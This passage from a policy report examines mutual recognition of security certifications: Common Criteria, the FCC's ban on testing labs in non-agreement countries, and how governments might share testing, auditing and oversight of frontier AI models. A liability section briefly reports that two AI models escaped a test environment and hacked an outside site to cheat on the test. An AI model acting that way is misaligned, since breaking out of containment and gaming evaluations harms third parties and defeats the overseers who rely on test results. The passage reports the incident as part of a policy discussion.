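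The Commission drew up EUCC under the same law as the stalled cloud scheme, but EUCC had the advantages of converting an agreement that had worked for 20 years and leaving out the question of who owns the vendor.

### Kallberg's warning

In *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, Kallberg (2012) doubted that Common Criteria could become a global standard because of its rigid framework, rapid changes in technology and the growing militarisation of cyberspace. His central argument was that Common Criteria has no permanent organisation to police it, and buyers have to believe that trust between governments will hold across geopolitical boundaries.

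A foreign buyer doesn't see most of what the evaluator saw, so it relies on the state that issued the certificate. That state may have an intelligence service that would like to break into the buyer's networks, and a rival has less to lose by cheating than an ally does. If relations get bad enough, the buyer can no longer rely on the certificate, even though the product hasn't changed. On this view, recognition can extend only as far as alliances do, and a worldwide scheme is stable only while no serious dispute arises between its members.

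Membership of the arrangement has grown since Kallberg wrote, and no country appears to have left over a political quarrel. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described large-scale American surveillance of allies, and reports that the US had monitored Angela Merkel's phone caused a crisis with Germany. Less than a year later, both countries were parties to the new arrangement. India and Pakistan, which fought briefly in May 2025, both belong to it, with India issuing certificates and Pakistan accepting them.

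This is good evidence against the idea that recognition collapses once trust fails, but it is weaker than it looks, because the members have promised one another very little since 2014. An EAL2 evaluation reveals few secrets to the evaluator and gives little protection against a capable spy. A government can keep accepting such certificates from a state it distrusts because it doesn't depend on them for anything important, and it can refuse them where it would, as with classified information.

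Kallberg's argument works better as an explanation of which countries trust each other, and with what. China and Russia both use national versions of the Common Criteria text, but neither belongs to the arrangement, so a common standard was not enough to bring them in. The deepest recognition exists among European states bound by treaties. Kallberg gave less weight to the technical explanation, but the 2014 change suggests that it matters too. Even close allies stopped promising to accept deep evaluations when they couldn't be sure their laboratories were doing the same work.

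### American phones, Chinese laboratories

The FCC's programme deals with a simpler question. Before most phones, routers and other radio devices can go on sale in the United States, a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 has to measure properties such as the strength and frequency of their signals. A telecommunications certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and certifies the device if it is within the limits.

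For years the FCC recognised only laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement. One such agreement, the 1998 deal between the US and the European Community, came into use for telecoms but failed for medical devices. In 2014 the FCC created a way to recognise accredited laboratories in other countries, and the change took effect in 2015.

By 2026, more than 75% of testing took place in countries without an agreement. FCC chairman Brendan Carr blames the 2015 decision for this in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026). The statement gives no figure for the years before the decision, so it doesn't establish how much testing moved because of the rule. Chinese factories make a large share of the world's electronics, and testing a prototype nearby is quicker than shipping it to the United States, which the rule change at least made possible.

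According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), the commission's rules already effectively prevent certification bodies from operating in countries without an agreement with the United States. A laboratory in Shenzhen could supply the measurements, but a firm in the United States or a partner country had to review them and certify the product. This division of labour was reasonable, although a reviewer who sees only a report can miss a test that the laboratory rigged or never ran.

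### From ownership to location

The FCC began with ownership, adopting rules on 22 May 2025 under which it no longer recognises laboratories or certification bodies that foreign adversaries own or control (FCC, 2025). By April 2026 it had refused or withdrawn recognition in 23 cases.

The FCC had recognised hundreds of laboratories in countries without an agreement, so the ownership rule removed only a small part of them. In 2025 it considered a broader ban on laboratories in those countries but postponed the decision, reasoning that the ownership rule already reduced the security risk. It said it would reconsider the ban after studying what laboratories disclosed about themselves.

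On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted on both a set of new rules and a proposal, and some readers confused the two. The rules it adopted give priority to devices tested in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement (FCC, 2026). They also strengthen checks on devices already on sale, create confidential channels for reporting violations, and require disclosure of the number and location of laboratories' staff. Most of these rules took effect on 15 June.

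The FCC had only proposed the ban on laboratories in countries without an agreement, but *FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries* (In Compliance, 2026) reported it as a final rule, and *FCC Moves to Ban Testing Labs in Countries Without Reciprocal Agreements* (Bureau Veritas, 2026) said that the commissioners had voted to prohibit recognition. A manufacturer that believed either report might have cancelled a contract with a Chinese laboratory months before any FCC decision.

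The FCC also asked for views on softer measures. One was a fee, suggested at $20,000, for each application that relied on a laboratory in a country without an agreement. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, pointed out that this would far exceed the cost of the testing itself, and listed India, Thailand and the Philippines among the countries affected, along with China. Another measure was a longer wait for approval, which would give officials time to examine the results more closely. That would have addressed the reliability of the tests directly without excluding anyone.

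### The October vote

Comments closed on 14 July. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, urged the FCC to withdraw recognition from existing laboratories as well as refusing new ones (FDD, 2026). It argued that this would protect supply chains and increase demand for laboratories in the US and allied countries.

American laboratories were more cautious. Their trade group asked the FCC to narrow the wording on accreditation, according to Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*. The draft would have ended recognition of any accreditation body that "conducts accreditation in" a country without an agreement. Under a literal reading, an American accreditor could have lost its FCC recognition for accrediting a food laboratory in Shanghai.

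*FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the commissioners unanimously adopted the final ban on 29 October. From 1 December 2028, the FCC will not recognise laboratories, certification bodies or accreditation bodies in "non-reciprocal economies". Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), China's official account, describes a ban on FCC-related work in those places, which suggests that the FCC did narrow the wording on accreditors.

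Carr said that laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025, while American ones tested about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). Laboratories elsewhere tested the remaining 14% or so. If the number of devices stays the same, in just over two years laboratories outside China will have to do about five and a half times as much FCC work as they do now. If American laboratories took on all the work, they would have to do more than 20 times as much.

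Two years is a longer transition than the Pentagon gave its contractors' assessors. Radio testing is also easier to expand than assessments that depend on scarce experts, because laboratories can buy shielded rooms and instruments and hire technicians. Vendors will still face higher prices and longer waits for a while, and small vendors will probably wait longest.

### Is reciprocity a security measure?

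Carr justified the ban on security and trade grounds. The security concern is that laboratories see confidential details of products months before launch, so they could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. The trade argument is that other countries should not have access to the American testing market while refusing to accept American results. RF Safety Laboratory, a testing company, had asked the FCC to withhold recognition from laboratories in countries that require domestic testing. China requires this for much of the radio equipment sold there, so the complaint is fair.

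A reciprocal agreement would remove the trade objection but do much less for security, because a laboratory in Shenzhen would remain subject to Chinese law and could copy a design just as easily. Carr argued that such agreements also give the FCC enough oversight to guarantee the integrity of testing. They may help, because a partner government can inspect a laboratory on the FCC's behalf. But if the FCC believes that Beijing would use laboratories for spying, it should not trust Beijing to inspect them.

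The ownership rule fit the security concern better. It targeted laboratories that a hostile government could direct through its stake in them, and it did not affect the Chinese branches of European and American testing companies. The new ban covers those branches too, because it depends on location. The best security argument for the ban is that, unlike an ownership rule, it protects against local legal orders.

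Each government blames the other for the lack of an agreement. In April the FCC (2026) quoted Carr as saying that most testing took place in countries that had "refused to commit" to treating American laboratories equally. According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry says it repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and the US responded negatively. Each side has an interest in its own version. If the Chinese account is right, the ban offers China a way back through reciprocity, but Washington has no intention of agreeing to it.

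American officials could easily help answer this question by saying what an acceptable agreement would contain. The FCC will keep an updated list of reciprocal economies, according to Greenbaum's *The FCC Is Trying To Ban Chinese Labs From Testing U.S. Gadgets* (2026). If India or Thailand signs an agreement and joins the list, the reciprocity condition will have done some good. The outlook for China is worse. Its commerce ministry has threatened "further necessary measures" and had already retaliated against earlier restrictions, according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026).

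### Which case does AI resemble?

Common Criteria suggests that states will accept each other's security evaluations when the evidence is shallow, even if they spy on each other. The FCC's laboratory programme is a partial exception. Measuring a router's signal is about as routine as testing gets, and another laboratory can repeat it, but the US still withdrew recognition once one rival country was doing four fifths of the work. Recognition seems safest when members are on tolerable terms and no single one dominates.

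An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI, looks most like an EAL2 certificate. The auditor doesn't have to see the model's weights, and a misleading certificate does little harm to a buyer that also tests the system. Governments could agree to accept these certificates from many countries without much risk, but like the Common Criteria members, they would be sharing the evidence that matters least.

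Product tests on fixed data are closer to the FCC's measurements, since a second laboratory could, for example, repeat a face-matching test and compare the error counts. If most of this testing ended up in one country, others might start to resent depending on it. That country could easily be the United States, and European or Indian officials could then repeat Carr's arguments almost unchanged.

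Attacking a model to find hidden dangers resembles evaluating a smart card. The evaluator needs deep access and learns things a spy would want, and two evaluators agree only if they know the same attacks. European agencies spent two decades building that common knowledge for chips, whose designs stay fixed once they leave the factory, while AI evaluators are trying to build it for models that change every few months.

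The collaborative profile is the most useful feature to copy. Allied health ministries could write one for software that reads mammograms, specifying how to measure accuracy and set the decision threshold, and accept results from any competent laboratory that tests against it. The first collaborative profiles for network equipment appeared in 2015, more than two years after the members agreed on the idea, so an AI profile would have to accommodate models released after drafting began.

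The EU already links cybersecurity certification to AI assurance in a small way. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A vendor with an EUCC certificate issued in Madrid might therefore not have to prove the same thing again in Warsaw, though the certificate would not show whether the model is accurate.

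## Can governments share the testing of the most capable models?

The most thorough AI testing covers only a few models, and most of it happens without certification. Government institutes and a few private groups do the work, usually by arrangement with the developer. Few people have the skills, so sharing the work would save a lot of effort, but governments have unusually good reasons to keep it to themselves.

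### Why these models are a special case

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a "frontier" model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all such models, so most governments are judging a foreign product with no domestic equivalent and have little authority over the company that made it.

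To measure what a model can do, testers also need a version without its safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the refusal shows that its safeguards work but not whether it could give the explanation without them. Unless the model's weights are public, only the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

Test findings can themselves be dangerous, for instance if they list which steps of making a pathogen a model explains well. An intelligence agency might also want to keep secret that a model is good at finding software flaws, so that it can use the model to find them.

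Frontier models also keep changing after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Who tests them now

| Tester | How it gets access | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers, often before release | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Agreements with developers, often before release | No |
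| EU AI Office | Legal powers over models on the EU market | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Contracts with developers, or the public product | No |

Britain's institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart belongs to NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. They published their findings together, but the scores weren't directly comparable because each institute ran its own set of hacking challenges.

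In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it the added job of representing American interests abroad, including by guarding against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In May 2026 CAISI signed further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are voluntary and give other governments no right to the results. CAISI's tests of American models may be accurate, but a foreign ministry reading them has to remember that CAISI also advocates for the industry.

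Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff to cover every frontier developer selling in Europe. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, so it could hire some of the private evaluators. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, which provides a legal route for sharing results, at least from the European side.

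So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups complained that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

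Private evaluators have expertise but little bargaining power. When developers give them access to confidential material, it is usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A government relying on a private evaluator's report would also need to see the contract.

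### What governments and companies signed in 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with smaller developers such as Mistral AI and Cohere. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

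The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. This would save weaker institutes a lot of work. But allies would most like to see the findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are the most likely to count as sensitive.

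The developers made a much weaker promise, to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices. They did not promise to let anyone test a model before release. The declaration also refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government can accept a foreign standard or insist on its own. The declaration contains no means of enforcement, and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement.

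Three days later, Britain and Norway signed a smaller agreement. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British institute and its Norwegian partner, AI Norway, will explore sharing their testing methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The ministers stated that this creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, so a Norwegian official couldn't rely on the statement to obtain a particular test result. Norway could still learn a great deal from it, since experienced testers can pass on advice in conversation that never appears in a report.

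### Three joint tests

Governments have more experience testing together than these statements suggest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises.

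| Exercise | Models | What the teams tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, inventing facts not in a supplied text, and ability in several languages | Several |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language tests | Whether safeguards hold in different languages, with a separate strand on cybersecurity | Ten |
| July 2025 | Two models as agents and two others as judges, in the strand on fraud and data leaks | Whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with a separate strand on hacking | Nine |

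An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending emails or running code, instead of only answering questions.

In the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the same model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The members documented their work so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. They then published lessons that focused more on method than on the scores, which was sensible because the model was already public and nobody was waiting for a verdict on it.

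The second exercise, led by Singapore, looked more closely at language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes its tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams compared human raters with an AI judge, which is much cheaper for thousands of answers. How well the safeguards held and how reliable the AI judge was both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that tested only in English could therefore honestly report conclusions that were wrong for Kenya. Members can divide this work easily, since a Kenyan team can check the Kiswahili answers and a Korean team the Korean ones, and no one else needs to repeat the checks.

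*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers the third exercise, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks and Britain led the work on hacking. Human raters again checked the AI judges, but they could see the judges' verdicts, which may have increased agreement between the two. The teams said they treated the results as secondary because testing agents was still so new.

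The United States is not listed as a participant in the language tests and took no part in the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who holds authority in shared evaluation, looked at each institute's part in all three exercises and found no later exercise published by the network. The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, has since concentrated on agreeing how to test. In July it published a guide on how to run an evaluation, track its results and debug it (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented an earlier list of agreed practices and open questions to American readers, so the US government had not abandoned the technical work.

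### When can one institute use another's result?

Small differences in how a test is run can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time. If a British team gives it one attempt, it will probably fail. If a Japanese team gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, its chance of passing rises to about 89%. Both results would be correct, but a minister comparing them would think one team had made a mistake.

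Scores also vary by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, two teams using identical methods will get scores more than 10 percentage points apart over a quarter of the time. An agreement to accept each other's results would need to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the grading method, and how large a gap between scores should prompt a review. The network's guides begin to cover these points.

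Governments can share evidence that a model is dangerous much more easily than evidence that it is safe. If the British institute gets a model to break into a well-defended test network and records each step, a Canadian official can accept that the model is capable of it without approving of Britain's methods. If the British institute reports that the model couldn't do it, the official has to ask how hard the testers tried, for how long, and whether they had a version without safeguards. Governments could therefore start by promising to warn one another of dangerous capabilities, and take longer to agree on what testing is enough to show that a model lacks them.

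The joint exercises also avoided the hardest problem, checking another institute's results on a closed model. They used Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download, so every institute could run its own copy. A Canadian team that doubts a British result on a closed model has to ask the developer for the same access to the same version, which the developer may no longer be running.

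Until that changes, governments should treat a foreign institute's result as evidence to examine, not as a pass that binds them. An institute that receives the logs and the model's answers can regrade a sample without access to the model. This would catch careless or biased grading with little effort, but it wouldn't reveal a missing test.

### Auditors that several governments could accept

Brundage and colleagues propose a different way of sharing, in which private auditors, commercial and non-profit, would check frontier developers' safety and security claims using deep access to confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its model weights, and how it makes decisions about safety.

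One proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. It recommends the first level, which is roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It calls for the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

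Two of their recommendations resemble the accreditation system for ordinary certifiers. One is a programme to accredit auditors, with tiers and specialities. The other is a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would write standards, subject to a government's final approval, and could withdraw accreditation from firms that fell short. Audit findings would also expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. This would suit frontier models much better than a three-year certificate, but any country accepting the audit would also have to receive the updates.

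One argument for private auditors is that governments may lack the expertise, staff or speed to do everything themselves. The EU, for example, has 36 evaluators. Another argument is independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence, and an institute that belongs to one government can't easily promise political independence. The department that houses CAISI promotes American technology. The British institute needs developers to keep cooperating voluntarily, which gives it a reason not to annoy them. A government could also pressure an evaluator, as the Pentagon pressured Anthropic.

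An auditor accredited in several countries would be harder for any one government to pressure. If the US government withdrew its approval over an unwelcome report, the firm could keep working for clients in Britain, Japan and the EU, and the other accreditors would want to know why. The developer would also face one in-depth audit instead of several, so fewer teams would have access to the model's weights and there would be fewer chances for someone to steal them.

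Some of the proposal's many contributors have a stake in it because they work for METR, Apollo Research or UL Solutions, all plausible candidates to be auditors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a government should expect potential auditors to favour more auditing. Being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

### Access, liability, secrecy and control

Developers can reasonably object that auditors might leak confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise files that no outsider may read, but the auditor would then have to trust its summaries. Governments may be a greater obstacle than companies. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and it could forbid American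 developers to show their models' weights to a foreign auditor, even one they were willing to hire.

Liability is harder to settle across borders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which would protect auditors who follow good practice from legal claims while still leaving victims someone to sue. But if a team in Oslo ran a similar test and the model broke into a hospital in Lisbon, a Norwegian safe harbour would not bind a Portuguese court. Auditors working in several countries would need either a treaty or expensive insurance, which small firms might not be able to get.

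Secrecy limits what even a universally trusted auditor can share. Under the proposal, the public would see a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would see all of it. Which regulators saw the full report would matter a great deal. An American developer might send the full report to American regulators and the redacted one to European regulators, who would then know that an audit had happened but not what it had found about biological weapons. As with defence testing, governments with the closest intelligence ties could probably arrange to exchange more. A modest alternative is to tell other governments only whether a model crossed an agreed danger threshold, which warns them without revealing the method.

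The objection about national control is the most serious, because somebody has to approve the body that oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues model theirs on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The PCAOB inspects foreign audit firms, but China refused to let it inspect Chinese ones for more than a decade. China gave way in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. A similar body for AI would have the same leverage and face the same resistance. If its authority came from Washington, European governments would again depend on American approval, and the fear of capture would shift from the auditors to the body overseeing them.

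Several governments could approve the body jointly, as the five medical regulators do with their shared audit programme. But those regulators already had ISO 13485 to work from, and frontier auditing has no such standard yet. A joint body could begin by accrediting auditors for narrow tasks where methods are more settled, such as checking how a developer protects its model weights.

### A body to oversee frontier AI?

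Finland and Norway have led a more ambitious effort. On 21 September 2026 their leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

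The appeal uses the cautious verb "explore", and signing it commits nobody to anything, but it has attracted support well beyond the Nordic countries. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as well as Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a Slovak report that Norway was asking the EU to concentrate on concrete results.

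Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. These are the countries with the most to verify. Britain, France and Japan later joined the Paris declaration, whose signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

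The American government opposes the whole idea. In June the State Department official Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework for AI and urged free-market countries to work together on innovation instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. Helberg also criticised governments that want to build every layer of their technology at home, which would be a good argument against requiring domestic evaluators if Washington applied it to itself. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but accepting oversight in principle does not mean it would let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese model.

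An institution without the United States or China could still write shared test methods, train evaluators in smaller countries and pass on warnings. It couldn't verify much about closed models unless their developers gave it access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed in Paris although the US government didn't, so some voluntary access is conceivable for as long as Washington tolerates it.

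Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, helped partly by voters' worries about AI and data centres. The new Congress can't make the president sign a global pact, but the Financial Times reported that Brussels saw the result as an opening for one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said it was pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the groups behind the open letter want the EU to support it. On 1 December BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning* reported that EU ministers had called for a worldwide agreement.

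The next attempts will come in 2027. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Norway will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries and plans to focus mainly on frontier AI safety, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). These countries are far less powerful than the G20, but they already trust one another and could agree to accept each other's evaluations without waiting for the United States or China.

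## What does national duplication cost, and how much could shared assessment save?

Most AI that governments buy is more ordinary than a frontier model, and a competent certifier can assess it without special access. For these products, the main cost of domestic certifier requirements is that vendors pay for the same assessment again in each country.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a company sells software that sorts applications for welfare benefits and wants to offer it in eight countries. A core assessment, covering the company's risk controls, its training data and the software's accuracy and security, costs €400,000. Checks specific to each country, such as tests in its language and against its welfare law, cost another €60,000 per country. These figures are illustrative, not market prices.

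| Arrangement | Core assessments | Sets of national checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country repeats everything | 8 | 8 | €3.68 million |
| Common core with national annexes | 1 | 8 | €880,000 |
| One assessment accepted everywhere | 1 | 1 | €460,000 |

The common core saves €2.8 million, or 76%, while letting every country keep its own checks. A single assessment accepted everywhere would save only another €420,000, and seven countries would lose the tests of their own language and law. Governments can therefore get about 87% of the possible saving without relying on other countries' judgment of local matters.

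The saving depends on how much of the work is common to all countries. If the core cost €100,000 and each country's checks cost €360,000, full duplication would still cost €3.68 million, but sharing the core would save only 19%. That split may be more realistic for a product like a legal advice chatbot, where most of what needs checking is specific to each country.

The cost also recurs when the product changes. If the company released a new version every year and each needed a full assessment, three years of duplicated assessments would cost about €11 million, compared with €2.6 million for a common core.

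### Who pays the difference

The vendor initially pays the extra €2.8 million to the certifiers as fees. The real loss is the experts' time. At an assumed €2,000 a day, the fees pay for 1,400 days of work, or more than six years for one person.

A large vendor can afford duplicate assessments more easily than a small one, because an assessment costs the same however much the vendor sells. Suppose a start-up would earn €300,000 in each of the eight countries before paying for assessments. Under full duplication it would lose €160,000 in every country, so it would sell in none of them. With a common core it would make about €1.5 million in total after paying for assessments. A rival that earned €5 million per country would sell in all eight either way, and would face one fewer competitor under duplication.

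Small countries lose for a similar reason. If the start-up could earn €200,000 in a small country, it would pay €60,000 to enter but not €460,000. A vendor that did enter would try to recover the €460,000 from its customers, which comes to €920 each for 500 public offices but €23,000 each for 20. The small country's officials may then waive the requirement so that they can get the product, which leaves them with less evidence than if they had accepted a foreign assessment from the start.

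### Do more teams find more flaws?

Repeating assessments might still be worth paying for if it made products safer. Suppose a pooled team of the best experts from several countries has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw, and a thinly staffed national team has a 50% chance. A buyer that insists on its own national team then pays more and is more likely to miss the flaw.

If all eight national teams examine the product independently, and each has a 50% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. The chance that at least one team finds it is about 99.6%, far higher than the pooled team's.

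But a buyer benefits from the other seven teams only if it hears what they found. Without sharing, each country still has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, so on average four would find it and the other four would buy the software unaware of it. Certifiers normally keep clients' information confidential, so by default they wouldn't share their findings. The vendor learns of every finding, and a good vendor would fix the flaw everywhere, but another might fix only the version for the country that complained.

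Real teams are also less independent than the calculation assumes. They use the same standards and public test sets, take similar courses and read the same vendor documents. If their shared method can't detect a flaw, all eight teams will miss it. Suppose this is true of 40% of serious flaws, and that each team finds five out of six of the rest. Each team still finds half of all serious flaws, but the eight together find only 60%, fewer than the pooled team finds. Something like this may explain why evaluators missed the flaw in Infineon's chips.

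More teams also raise more false alarms. If each team has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound product, there is a one in three chance that at least one of the eight will do so.

Governments that want a second opinion can pool two teams instead of duplicating the full assessment in each country. If the teams worked independently and used different methods, they would find the flaw with a probability of 0.91. Including the national checks, this would cost €1.28 million, about a third of the price of full duplication. A third team would raise the probability to 0.97 for another €400,000. This assumes that the teams share their findings with all eight buyers, because a finding kept by one country protects only that country.

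### What AI assessments cost in practice

There doesn't seem to be a published market price for an AI audit, so it is hard to say how realistic €400,000 is. Better figures exist for some parts of the cost. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the cost of running HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University. The Stanford team tested 30 models on seven qualities, including accuracy and bias. It spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processing on specialised chips for the open ones. This is a small sum per model, but HELM consists mostly of questions, and testing agents that work on a task for hours costs more.

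People are probably the larger expense. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted an American bias test that did not cover caste. Before they could test any models, they checked the questions by hand, hired people to judge whether each one made sense in India, translated them into seven languages, had human translators correct the results, and devised new scoring methods. This kind of work belongs in a national annex, and it would have taken longer if the evaluators had also had to invent the original test.

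There is little evidence on waiting times for AI assessments, and the closest comparison is Common Criteria. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology department (DSIT), cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria evaluations took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. If AI assessments took as long, a vendor that released a new version every few months would often receive a certificate for software it no longer sold. Eight assessments in a row would take four to eight years. Running them at the same time would be quicker but would require eight teams.

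### Too few people to do the work

Those teams would be hard to staff. Britain probably has one of the larger AI assurance industries, with at least 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, according to DSIT, or about 24 per company. Even there, firms told the department that they struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and standards well enough. Small firms found it hardest to recruit and keep staff.

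DSIT also found it difficult to judge the quality of what these firms sell. Some organisations offered certificates in AI assurance skills, but UKAS had accredited none of those organisations. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum report that suggested up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Requiring a domestic certifier therefore does not ensure that the certifier is good.

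The department considered certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms, but decided that the market was not yet mature enough for either to work well. It chose to start with individual practitioners, through training and perhaps eventually a professional register. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to build the profession, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The consortium plans a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a guide to the information that assessors need from vendors, as BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* explains.

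This is a sensible order, but it will take years to produce many assessors. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, one practitioner said "there's no university course for this". The register could also leave Britain with a domestic certifier requirement it never decided to adopt, if British buyers came to require registered assessors and the register ignored foreign qualifications.

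Governments are short of the same kinds of experts. Researchers at Imperial College London found that British defence and security organisations sought outside assessors partly because they lacked skilled staff. American defence buyers ran short of certifiers even for ordinary cybersecurity. The figures of 70% and 50% in the example reflect this scarcity, since dividing a small pool of experts among eight countries can easily produce eight weak teams instead of one strong one.

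### Countries with almost no assessors

Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, who described much worse shortages. Her evidence is mostly their observations from the field. Certifiers in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work, and skilled people often leave for better pay abroad. India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety, and Brazil about $7 million. In 2025, the British institute received $65 million and the American institute $82 million. The budgets differ somewhat in what they cover, but not enough to explain the gap.

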